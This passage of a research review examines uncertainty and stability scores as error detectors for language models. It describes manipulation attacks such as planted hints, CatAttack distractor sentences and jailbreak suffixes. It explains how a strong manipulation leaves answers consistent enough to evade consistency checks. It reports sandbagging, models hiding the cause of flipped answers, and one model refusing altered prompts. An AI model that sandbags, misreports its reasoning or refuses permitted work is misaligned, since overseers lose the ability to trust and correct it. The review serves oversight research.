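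Final-step entropy is a poor substitute for self-consistency, though. The five answers all follow the same finished reasoning, so they will usually agree even if the reasoning is wrong, whereas self-consistency samples new reasoning each time. The paper reports that its method uses about 1,500 tokens per question and contrasts this with the 10 to 40 samples that self-consistency needs. But if a solution takes 300 tokens, 1,500 tokens is enough for five complete solutions, and Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10. A fair comparison would therefore be with a vote among five newly sampled solutions.

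A brief search found no study that compares a Lyapunov exponent or a Jacobian norm, both borrowed from dynamical systems, with semantic entropy on the same reasoning problems. Jaca and colleagues measured sensitivity without scoring answers. Li, Wu and colleagues estimate the exponent as a linear function of attention entropy, which they justify as an approximation near a low-entropy state. Because a linear function with a positive slope preserves order, ranking answers by this estimate is the same as ranking them by average attention entropy, and its AUROC would not show how well the exponent itself ranks answers. Jones came closest to the missing comparison, but used first-token entropy instead of semantic entropy, and found that first-token entropy accounted for nearly all of the link between chaos and errors.

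### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, measured how often semantic entropy fails to flag a wrong answer because every sample falls into one cluster, which makes the entropy zero. They tested up to four models on seven sets of questions, usually with ten samples per question. The share of wrong answers with zero entropy ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on a set about financial texts. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62 on every set.

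Some of this failure probably comes from the clustering. Kuhn and colleagues merged two answers only if each entailed the other, but Pawar and colleagues merged answers whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.80 to 0.95. Two financial statements that differ by a single figure can easily exceed that threshold.

Their results support this explanation. They also calculated von Neumann entropy, which uses the same similarities without a threshold. For two answers with a similarity of 0.9, dividing the similarity matrix by 2 gives eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, whose entropy is 0.20. A threshold of 0.85 would merge the answers and give an entropy of zero. With GPT-5.4, dropping the threshold raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial texts and from 0.50 to 0.77 on handwritten cheques. The samples must therefore have differed in ways that were lost in the clustering.

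Token probabilities can add information even when all the samples have the same meaning. Pawar and colleagues' TopK score combines the average entropy of the leading token candidates with the variation in confidence between samples. With GPT-5.4, it beat standard semantic entropy on all seven question sets, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.81. A classifier trained on both kinds of signal did best in nearly half of the comparisons across models and sets. But on some sets, more than half of the wrong answers whose samples all had the same meaning also had a lower TopK score, indicating more confidence, than the median right answer. The sets contain at most 200 questions each, and on every set the leading method's margin of error overlapped a competitor's.

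Other recent work keeps the clusters but forms them more carefully. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) choose the number of clusters separately for each question and reject any grouping that contains a loose cluster. They report results competitive with the entailment method on models of about 7 billion parameters. But they tune two settings on labelled answers for every combination of model and question set, whereas one of semantic entropy's main advantages is that it needs no labelled answers.

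For mathematics and logic, Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, look for instability among solutions that reach the same answer. The model writes five solutions, then judges which is better in four pairings that connect all five. Software turns these judgments into a distribution π, which gives better solutions more weight, and repeats the process with different pairings. Two scores follow, where H is entropy:

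within-trial ambiguity = average of H(π)

across-trial instability = H(average π) − average of H(π)

The second has the same form as the disagreement score in TokUR, but it measures disagreement between rankings instead of between noisy copies of the model. In the paper's example, five solutions all give the same wrong answer, 20, and one moves from first to last place between trials.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, combining within-trial ambiguity with the entropy of the vote raised the AUROC for Qwen3-32B from 0.82 to 0.88. For the other four models the gain was 0.02 to 0.03. On HotpotQA, where questions depend more on retrieving facts, combining them didn't help the two strongest models.

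These AUROCs don't measure the detection of wrong answers in the usual sense. Chaudhury and colleagues call a question unreliable unless all five samples are right, so every split vote counts as unreliable by definition. The entropy of the vote can then fail only on unanimous errors, which tie with the unanimous right answers at zero. If u is the share of unreliable questions with unanimous errors, its AUROC is

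(1 − u) + u/2 = 1 − u/2

An AUROC of 0.817 gives u = 0.37. So Qwen3-32B gave the same wrong answer five times on more than a third of the unreliable questions, assuming the software recognised equivalent answers.

By the same reasoning, the combined score must separate unanimous errors from unanimous right answers with an AUROC of at least 0.68 to reach 0.882 overall. The rankings' contribution is modest, but it helps with errors that a five-sample vote can't detect at all. The rankings also require many extra calls to the model, and the same computation could instead generate more solutions, some of which might disagree with the first five.

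### Trained probes as a further baseline

A trained probe is a small classifier that uses a model's hidden states to estimate whether an answer is right. It needs labelled examples and access to the hidden states, but no resampling. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table gives the AUROCs.

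| Model | Semantic entropy | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy should do badly here because a model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it. But the comparison may also favour the probes. Cho and colleagues gave the models prewritten right and wrong answers, while semantic entropy is a score for a question, not for a particular answer. If both answers to a question received the same score, semantic entropy could not have distinguished them, however well it predicts a model's own mistakes.

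The advantage also depends on the questions. On three sets about science, common sense and fact-checking, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, about the same as a classifier based on hidden states. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on those sets, depending on the model. Training on several sets together raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. So an overseer can't assume that an existing probe will work on a new kind of problem.

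Agreement among a model's sampled answers can provide training labels. Ni and colleagues trained models to predict their own self-consistency from the question alone, which requires no reference answers, then corrected the predictions with 1,000 labelled examples. This achieved about 98% of the performance of training on more than 560,000 labels, an approach that had beaten the best untrained method by over 17%. After training, the model estimates its confidence before it answers, without resampling. A stability score whose main advantage is that it needs little compute therefore has to be compared with this method as well.

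Changes in a probe's output during a response can also be informative. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) apply a probe at every token of the reasoning and calculate features such as the variance, slope and peaks of its estimates. Their main task was to predict whether a model's final response would be harmful. These features raised AUROC by 0.22 on average in cases where the ordinary probe scored below 0.70.

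Part of that improvement may come from correcting a probe that ranks examples in the wrong order. With Gemma-4-12B on the Aegis safety dataset, the ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.31, and the features raised it to 0.80. Reversing the probe's scores would have brought the AUROC to 0.69, achieving more than three quarters of that gain without the features. With Qwen3-4B on the same dataset, where the ordinary probe already reached 0.88, the features lowered the AUROC slightly unless the researchers trained the second classifier on Aegis.

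### What a new signal has to add

A score can predict errors well by itself and still add very little to the information an overseer already has. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested whether this is true of hidden states. They trained one classifier on a baseline of the prompt, the response text, its length and format, token probabilities and agreement across samples. They trained another on the baseline plus hidden states, then compared the two on the same held-out questions.

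Both tasks used cybersecurity questions. In one, the model had to recall the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an error meant naming an identifier that doesn't exist. The other was multiple choice. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
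| Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states scored 0.915 on their own, but adding them to the baseline improved it by only 0.004, partly because a baseline of 0.971 leaves little room for improvement. A paper that reported only the 0.915 would make them look like an excellent detector. In multiple choice, hidden states did better than the whole baseline but still added only 0.039 to it.

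The gain also depends on the baseline, since a weak one can make any new signal look valuable. When the multiple-choice baseline included the text of the chosen option but not the model's full response, hidden states appeared to add 0.060 to the AUROC. Adding the full response improved the baseline and reduced the gain to 0.039, while the combined AUROC barely changed.

Neither task involves long reasoning, so the figures of 0.004 and 0.039 don't apply to stability scores. The method does apply, but none of the exponents, Jacobian norms or embedding scores covered so far has passed such a test. An instability score with an AUROC of 0.70 may not improve on a vote among ten samples.

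### A fair test

A fair test would score the same answers with every method. The problem set should be large enough for the model to make several hundred errors. For each problem, the test should record the model's answer, ten further samples, the token probabilities and the stability score.

The methods should be compared using equal computation. Scoring ten samples with Wen and colleagues' adversarial score would add only about 2% to the computation used to generate them, so it makes sense to compare ten samples with the score against ten without it. Resampling partway through a run takes much more computation. For a 240-token run, the method of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues uses about as many tokens as 130 fresh answers, so it would have to beat a vote among 130 samples.

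A score can have a high AUROC just by tracking how difficult the problems are. Suppose a model gets 5% of 500 easy problems wrong and 50% of 500 hard ones. A score that only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.78, although it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either group. Answer length causes the same problem, so the baseline should include both length and a measure of difficulty, such as the model's average accuracy on similar problems.

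Another control, which Iwase and colleagues used, is to compare right and wrong answers to the same problem. Self-consistency normally gives one score per question, so this comparison requires scoring each answer by the share of samples that agree with it. If ten samples split 7–2–1, the three answers score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

The researchers should choose every threshold and setting on one group of problems and report results on another. All samples and paraphrases of a problem must stay in the same group, or a classifier can learn the answers to particular problems. The researchers can then train one classifier on the vote share, the entropy of the vote, token probabilities, length and difficulty, and a second on all of these plus the stability score. The difference between the two classifiers' AUROCs on the held-out problems, reported with a confidence interval, measures how much the stability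 score adds to the other features.

Researchers should also report the result separately for problems on which all ten samples agree. Self-consistency and semantic entropy each give all of these problems the same score, so any success there would be new information. This part of the test needs many problems. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and 20 of those errors are unanimous, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.65 would be about ±0.13, which barely excludes the 0.5 expected from guessing. With ten times as many problems, it would shrink to about ±0.04.

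### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a score catches 60% of the wrong answers while flagging 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Right answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All answers | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 24% of the flagged answers are wrong. The score still saves work, because checking 125 answers at random would find about 6 errors instead of 30. If only 5 answers in 1,000 were wrong, the same score would flag 3 of them along with about 100 correct answers. So as models improve, a score with the same AUROC produces more false alarms for each error it finds.

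Adding a second score can increase the number of false alarms per error caught. Suppose the overseer already uses self-consistency with the error rates in the table, adds a perturbation score with the same rates, and checks every answer that either one flags. If the two scores are independent, together they catch 42 errors and raise about 180 false alarms. That is about seven more false alarms for each of the 12 extra errors, compared with about three for each of the first 30. If the scores tend to catch the same errors, the second one adds fewer than 12. To see whether the second score helps, the overseer can tighten the thresholds until the combination raises no more than the original 95 false alarms, then count how many of the 50 errors it catches.

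## Testing whether instability reveals manipulable reasoning

Instability on a clean prompt might warn an overseer which answers someone could change, and instability on a manipulated prompt might warn that someone has already changed one. Researchers have some evidence that the first warning works, mostly when the experimenter deliberately pushes the answer instead of resampling it or adding noise. The second warning is less reliable because a successful manipulation can leave the model as consistent as it was before.

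### Random and chosen directions

Suppose a network amplifies one direction out of 4,096 tenfold and blocks the rest. A random nudge of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/64 along the amplified direction, so it changes the output by about 10/64, or 0.16. A nudge of the same length along that direction changes the output by 10. Even the largest change from 1,000 random nudges would typically be only about 0.5. If the network instead passed the other 4,095 directions on unchanged, a random nudge would typically come out just 1.2% longer, and the network would appear to amplify almost nothing.

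Random noise is less misleading when the experimenter measures a single number, such as a logit margin. For small nudges in this space, the worst nudge changes any margin 64 times as much as a typical random one, so random noise still ranks the margins by sensitivity. A flip rate loses this information. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and random nudges typically change it by 0.05. A flip would require a change ten times the typical size, so the flip rate is zero, but the worst nudge of the same length changes the margin by 3.2 and flips the token. An experimenter who uses random noise should therefore record how far the margin moves as well as whether the token changes.

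Most attackers can only change words, but choosing those words carefully makes an attack more effective. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) tested an early question-answering model by adding phrases with no relevant content to the questions. Four phrases built from words that strongly influenced the model cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while phrases built from words with little influence cut it only to 27.1%. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) found a similar gap in text classifiers. Attacks using three random words succeeded 4 to 21% of the time, depending on the dataset, while attacks using three chosen words succeeded 19 to 36% of the time. Both experiments used models far weaker than current ones, but they show that a low flip rate under random edits is poor evidence of resistance to carefully chosen ones.

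### Whether doubtful answers are easier to move

A model's uncertain answers seem likely to be easier to change, and *AMEL* (2026) supports this for yes-or-no judgements that follow a series of earlier messages. To measure uncertainty, the author ran each question ten times without those messages and calculated the entropy of the answers. The earlier messages shifted the most uncertain judgements by an average of 0.135 on the study's bias score, compared with 0.041 for judgements that were the same all ten times.

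The rank correlation between entropy and the size of the bias was 0.47, but chance probably inflates it. When a model's answers vary, the estimated bias varies too, so its absolute size tends to be larger even if the messages have no effect. The averages don't have this problem. They also show that a screen based on entropy would miss about 72% of the total shift, because that share came from judgements that had looked perfectly stable, which made up 6,203 of the 7,079 observations.

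Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested whether a model's initial confidence predicts which of its correct answers flip. They gave six open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from seven datasets and recorded the probability of each option. Then they asked again with added text. In the main condition, this text was six copies of "The answer is X", where X was whichever wrong option the model had rated most likely.

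| Text added before the second answer | Correct answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six claims for an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Initial confidence predicted the flips with a median AUROC of only 0.62 across models and datasets, with a range of below 0.5 to about 0.9. Even when a model had given the right option a probability above 0.99, the unattributed wrong answer flipped 52 to 70% of its answers. These models answered without writing out any reasoning, so a long chain of thought might offer more protection or a better estimate of confidence.

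High accuracy on clean prompts does not guarantee that a model will keep its correct answers under pressure. On 304 causal-reasoning cases in *CausalT5k* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 96.7% correctly at first but only 27.3% after pressure to reconsider. GPT-5.2 started lower, at 87.8%, and finished at 84.5%. GPT-3.5, a much older model, improved from 61.8% to 87.2%, correcting all its wrong answers but abandoning about a fifth of its right ones.

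### Closeness and susceptibility

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues give a good explanation of why confidence predicts flips so weakly. They tested three small reasoning models with chains of thought on 800 multiple-choice questions each. They ran each question 200 or 500 times without a hint and as many times with a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". Other runs replaced the dog with a friend or a professor. With this many runs, they could measure how the hint changes the probability of an answer.

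They work with odds, which are p/(1 − p) for an answer with probability p, and write the effect of a hint as

odds with the hint = odds without the hint × exp(Δ)

Δ = α + η

Here α depends only on who gives the hint, and η is the susceptibility of that question and suggested answer. The probabilities of the other answers shrink in proportion. The average Δ was roughly the same at every clean probability between 10% and 90%, so a model's uncertainty about an answer did not, on average, predict a larger Δ.

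The same Δ can still have very different effects. For the small model Qwen 3.5 2B, the dog's hint had an average Δ of 2.40, which multiplies the odds by 11.

| Probability of the suggested answer without a hint | With an average dog hint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 55% |
| 30% | 83% |
| 50% | 92% |

Whether an answer flips therefore depends on how close the alternative already is to a majority and how susceptible the question is to the hint. Resampling the clean prompt measures closeness but not susceptibility, so it can make an answer look more stable than it is. For example, a correct answer given in 90% of samples loses its majority under an average dog hint if the other 10% all gave the suggested answer.

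Following a hint isn't always a mistake, because a professor may well know the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore also told the models how accurate the source was. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of three wrong options at random, Bayes' rule gives

Δ = ln(3r/(1 − r))

A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so Δ should be zero, but it was 2.70 for Qwen and 1.59 for Gemma 4 E2B. Even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have ruled out the suggested answer, Δ was 2.00 and 1.72, respectively. Suggestions that give no evidence for the answer can therefore still influence these models.

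### Using one hint to predict another

One can measure susceptibility by giving the model a harmless hint and recording how far its answer moves. Across questions, the shifts from the friend's and the dog's hints correlated at 0.78 to 0.89, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues then tested whether ordinary hints predict the response to a source described as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". This source had a much smaller average effect (Δ = 0.44).

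They took 425 questions for which the hint suggested a wrong answer to Qwen and sorted them into ten groups by the clean probability of that answer. Within each group, they selected the 20% of questions that had moved most under the friend's hint. On these 89 questions, the malicious hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 10.7 points. For a random selection from the same groups, the changes were 5.9 and 3.2 points.

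This is the clearest demonstration that a measurement made in advance can identify manipulable answers. Because the random selection came from the same groups, the improvement can't simply reflect differences in clean probability. But ranking the questions took 500 hinted runs and 200 clean runs per question, and the experiment used one model with 2 billion parameters. Anyone using the method would also have to guess which wrong answer an attacker would suggest, though the second most common answer in the clean samples is an obvious candidate.

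A model's susceptibility to one kind of pressure may not predict its susceptibility to another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares users who state an opinion with users who dispute the model's answer, and finds that the model rankings under these two pressures are almost unrelated when models restate their answers freely. That study compared models, whereas Guo and colleagues compared questions within a model and used hints with nearly identical wording. An overseer should therefore use a test hint that resembles the expected attack.

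Larger reasoning models still often follow hints. In *Lie to Me* (2026), twelve of them switched to the hinted answer between 20.2% and 44.6% of the time, averaged over six kinds of hint. These rates measure how often hints work, but not whether instability on the clean prompt could have identified the affected questions.

### CatAttack and other distractions

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) introduces CatAttack, which searches for irrelevant sentences that suggest no answer but still make a model fail at mathematics. One model rewrites a problem up to 20 times, a second tries to solve each version, and a third checks the answers. To save money, the researchers searched against DeepSeek V3 and then tried the successful versions on DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model.

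For 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had originally solved, the search found a modified version that V3 got wrong. R1 also failed on 114 of these versions. People who checked the modified problems found that only 60% had kept their original meaning, and that the model had made a real error on about 80% of those. So roughly half of the search's apparent successes were genuine.

The researchers then extracted three sentences that they could add to any problem: advice about saving money, a claim that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question asking whether the answer could be around 175. On 225 new problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as failed if R1 got it wrong with any of the three sentences. This increase is weaker evidence that the sentences caused errors than it looks, because a model with a constant 1.5% chance of error would fail at least once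 in three independent attempts about 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). Real errors tend to recur on the same problems, which would lower that figure, but a fair baseline still needs three attempts at each original problem.

The results for each sentence avoid this problem. The money advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and the question about 175 doubled it, while the sentence about cats left it unchanged. The question about 175 is also the least irrelevant of the three, since it suggests a number. R1 made so few errors that a handful of problems could change these ratios. Rajeev and colleagues found a larger effect on length. Adding the sentences at least doubled the length of R1's response in 16.2% of cases. An overseer could notice the extra length even when the answer is right, although a difficult problem can also lengthen a response.

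Later tests with other kinds of distraction found larger losses. Reasoning models in *DAGGER* (2026) lost 14 to 20 points of accuracy when mathematics problems contained distracting details. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025), one model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell almost to zero, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most robust in every task. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and Pekhimenko (2026) changed the formatting and structure of problems. They found that frontier models were mostly robust, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts, and that open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. The vulnerability varies greatly between models, so a threshold set on one model may be useless on another.

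### When a manipulated answer looks stable

Guo and colleagues' formula also shows why agreement between samples can fail to reveal a manipulation. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the wrong one 5% of the time. The table shows what happens as the hint gets stronger.

| Δ | Samples with the wrong answer | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
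| 1.5 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 4.5 | 83% | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 96% | 0.96 | 0.18 |

A medium-strength hint makes the samples disagree, which would alert the overseer. A strong hint makes them agree again, so the final row looks slightly more reliable than the first, even though the answer is now almost always wrong. Semantic entropy misses these wrong answers because the samples agree, just as it misses an error that a model repeats without any hint.

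Hu and Qu's measurements fit this pattern. When a model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one being pushed, the wrong answer's probability rose from 0.06 to an average of 0.92, so about nine in ten samples would repeat it. In this sense, an attacker can manipulate the confidence score just by manipulating the answer.

Hu and Qu also report that rescaling the model's scores by a temperature never restored the original answer, which was inevitable because dividing every score by the same positive number can't change their order. More usefully, they found that the models rarely disclosed the cause of a flip. When asked to justify flips caused by the unattributed wrong answer, the models gave reasons based on the content of the question in 95% of cases.

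Planted reasoning can also stabilise a model's answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports that a derivation inserted into the conversation can protect a wrong answer against pressure as well as a right one. A model that holds its position when challenged may therefore be holding one that somebody else planted.

The overseer can still delete the suspicious text and compare the model's new answer with the original. In the table's last row, deleting the hint would change the answer in most runs. The overseer would need a control for this comparison, since even neutral reminders flipped 19.7% of correct answers in Hu and Qu's experiment. Many prompts also contain no obviously suspicious sentence, so the software has to find the influential words itself.

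### The direction of a change

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, look for such words. They study questions in which the model must choose between two people and has learned the relevant facts, but an association with the wrong person may mislead it. In one example, the model must decide whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was never associated with an act called the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model picks him, possibly because it associates him more strongly with the record label.

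To measure a keyword's influence, the researchers replace its embeddings with the average embedding and record how the model's preference between the two answers changes. For questions about scientists, the average size of this change was 0.453 when the model was wrong and 0.500 when it was right, so sensitivity alone couldn't separate errors from correct answers. Correct answers should also be sensitive to the clue that settles the question.

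The model's new preference is more informative. Suppose the model prefers its chosen answer by 0.3 in one case and 0.6 in another, and removing a keyword lowers both preferences by 0.6. In the first case, the model now prefers the other answer by 0.3, which suggests that the keyword was outweighing evidence for that answer. In the second, the model now prefers neither answer, as we would expect if the keyword was the evidence for a correct answer.

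Tong and colleagues turn this into a two-stage detector. They first find the keyword that most influences the choice, then remove it and measure the influence of the remaining keywords. If the original answer was wrong, the right clue should now become influential, but if the answer was right, the remaining keywords should matter less. A classifier trained on labelled examples combines these measurements.

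On questions about scientists for which the researchers had verified that Llama-3.1-8B knew the facts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.518 for semantic entropy. A detector trained only on scientists also reached 0.931 on athletes, musicians and buildings. This is strong evidence that perturbation can find errors that resampling misses, although the comparison somewhat favours the trained detector because semantic entropy uses no labels.

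The advantage didn't extend to mathematical reasoning. On GSM8K, the detector's AUROC was 0.747, compared with 0.806 for a method based on hidden states and 0.790 for one that compares samples. A mistake in a long calculation may not depend on any single keyword. Tong and colleagues studied misleading associations the model had learned in training, rather than phrases planted by an attacker. Removing a planted hint should produce a similar recovery, but the detector still needs to be tested on manipulated prompts.

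### Detecting jailbreak prompts

Some detectors use sensitivity to recognise jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety training. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) describes one called Gradient Cuff. It samples several responses to a prompt and calculates the share that aren't refusals. If this share is below half, it flags the prompt. Otherwise it adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, samples again and estimates how steeply the share changes. A steep change counts as evidence of a jailbreak, with the threshold set on harmless prompts to limit false alarms.

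Chen illustrates the idea with 100 ordinary prompts and 100 jailbreak prompts for Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The jailbreaks came from an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request. Under noise, the model kept answering nearly all the ordinary prompts but soon began to refuse the jailbreaks.

This seems to conflict with the finding that manipulated answers can be very stable. The likely explanation is that the algorithm's string depends on an exact combination of tokens, which noise disrupts, while a hint in plain English works through its meaning. Gradient Cuff substantially reduced the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak, including role-playing prompts, but an average doesn't show whether the role-playing prompts were equally fragile. Detection is also easier for jailbreaks because a refusal is the expected response to a harmful request,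 whereas a mathematics problem has no such default answer.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) use no perturbation in *What Intermediate Layers Know*. They run the prompt through the model once, apply the logit lens to a middle layer and calculate the entropy of its next-token prediction at every position in the prompt. Their best-known summary is simple:

monotonicity = share of consecutive positions at which entropy moves in the expected direction

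Harmful prompts are expected to lower monotonicity in Llama and Qwen and raise it in Gemma. Averaged over six pairings of harmful and ordinary prompts, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.941 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and 0.759 for Gemma-7b. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in style, the averages fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma, so the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. The score apparently depends more on how people phrase a request than on whether it is harmful.

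Nikolenko and colleagues state that they didn't check whether any prompt succeeded, so their score classifies prompts and doesn't show whether the model's behaviour changed. Two of their three models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b, are base versions without the later training that teaches refusal, so a jailbreak would have had little to overcome. To learn whether a manipulation worked, an overseer would have to label each response as a refusal or a compliance and test whether the score separates the two among jailbreak prompts.

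### When noise improves the result

Adding noise to a model's weights usually lowers its performance, so an improvement can be a sign that the model was deliberately doing badly, which is known as sandbagging. Tice and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, instructed or trained models to underperform on multiple-choice questions, then added random noise to the weights. In many cases the models' scores rose considerably. Plausibly, underperforming requires extra processing on top of finding the right answer, and noise disrupts the extra processing first.

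The size of the improvement affects what an evaluator can conclude from it. Suppose a model deliberately scores 10% on questions with four options. Noise that only scrambled its answers would raise the score towards 25%, the level expected from guessing, without restoring any ability. A rise to 60% could not come from guessing and would show that the model had been able to answer many more questions. An evaluator should also test the same noise levels on a model that isn't holding back, to measure how much a score can rise by chance when only the best result is reported.
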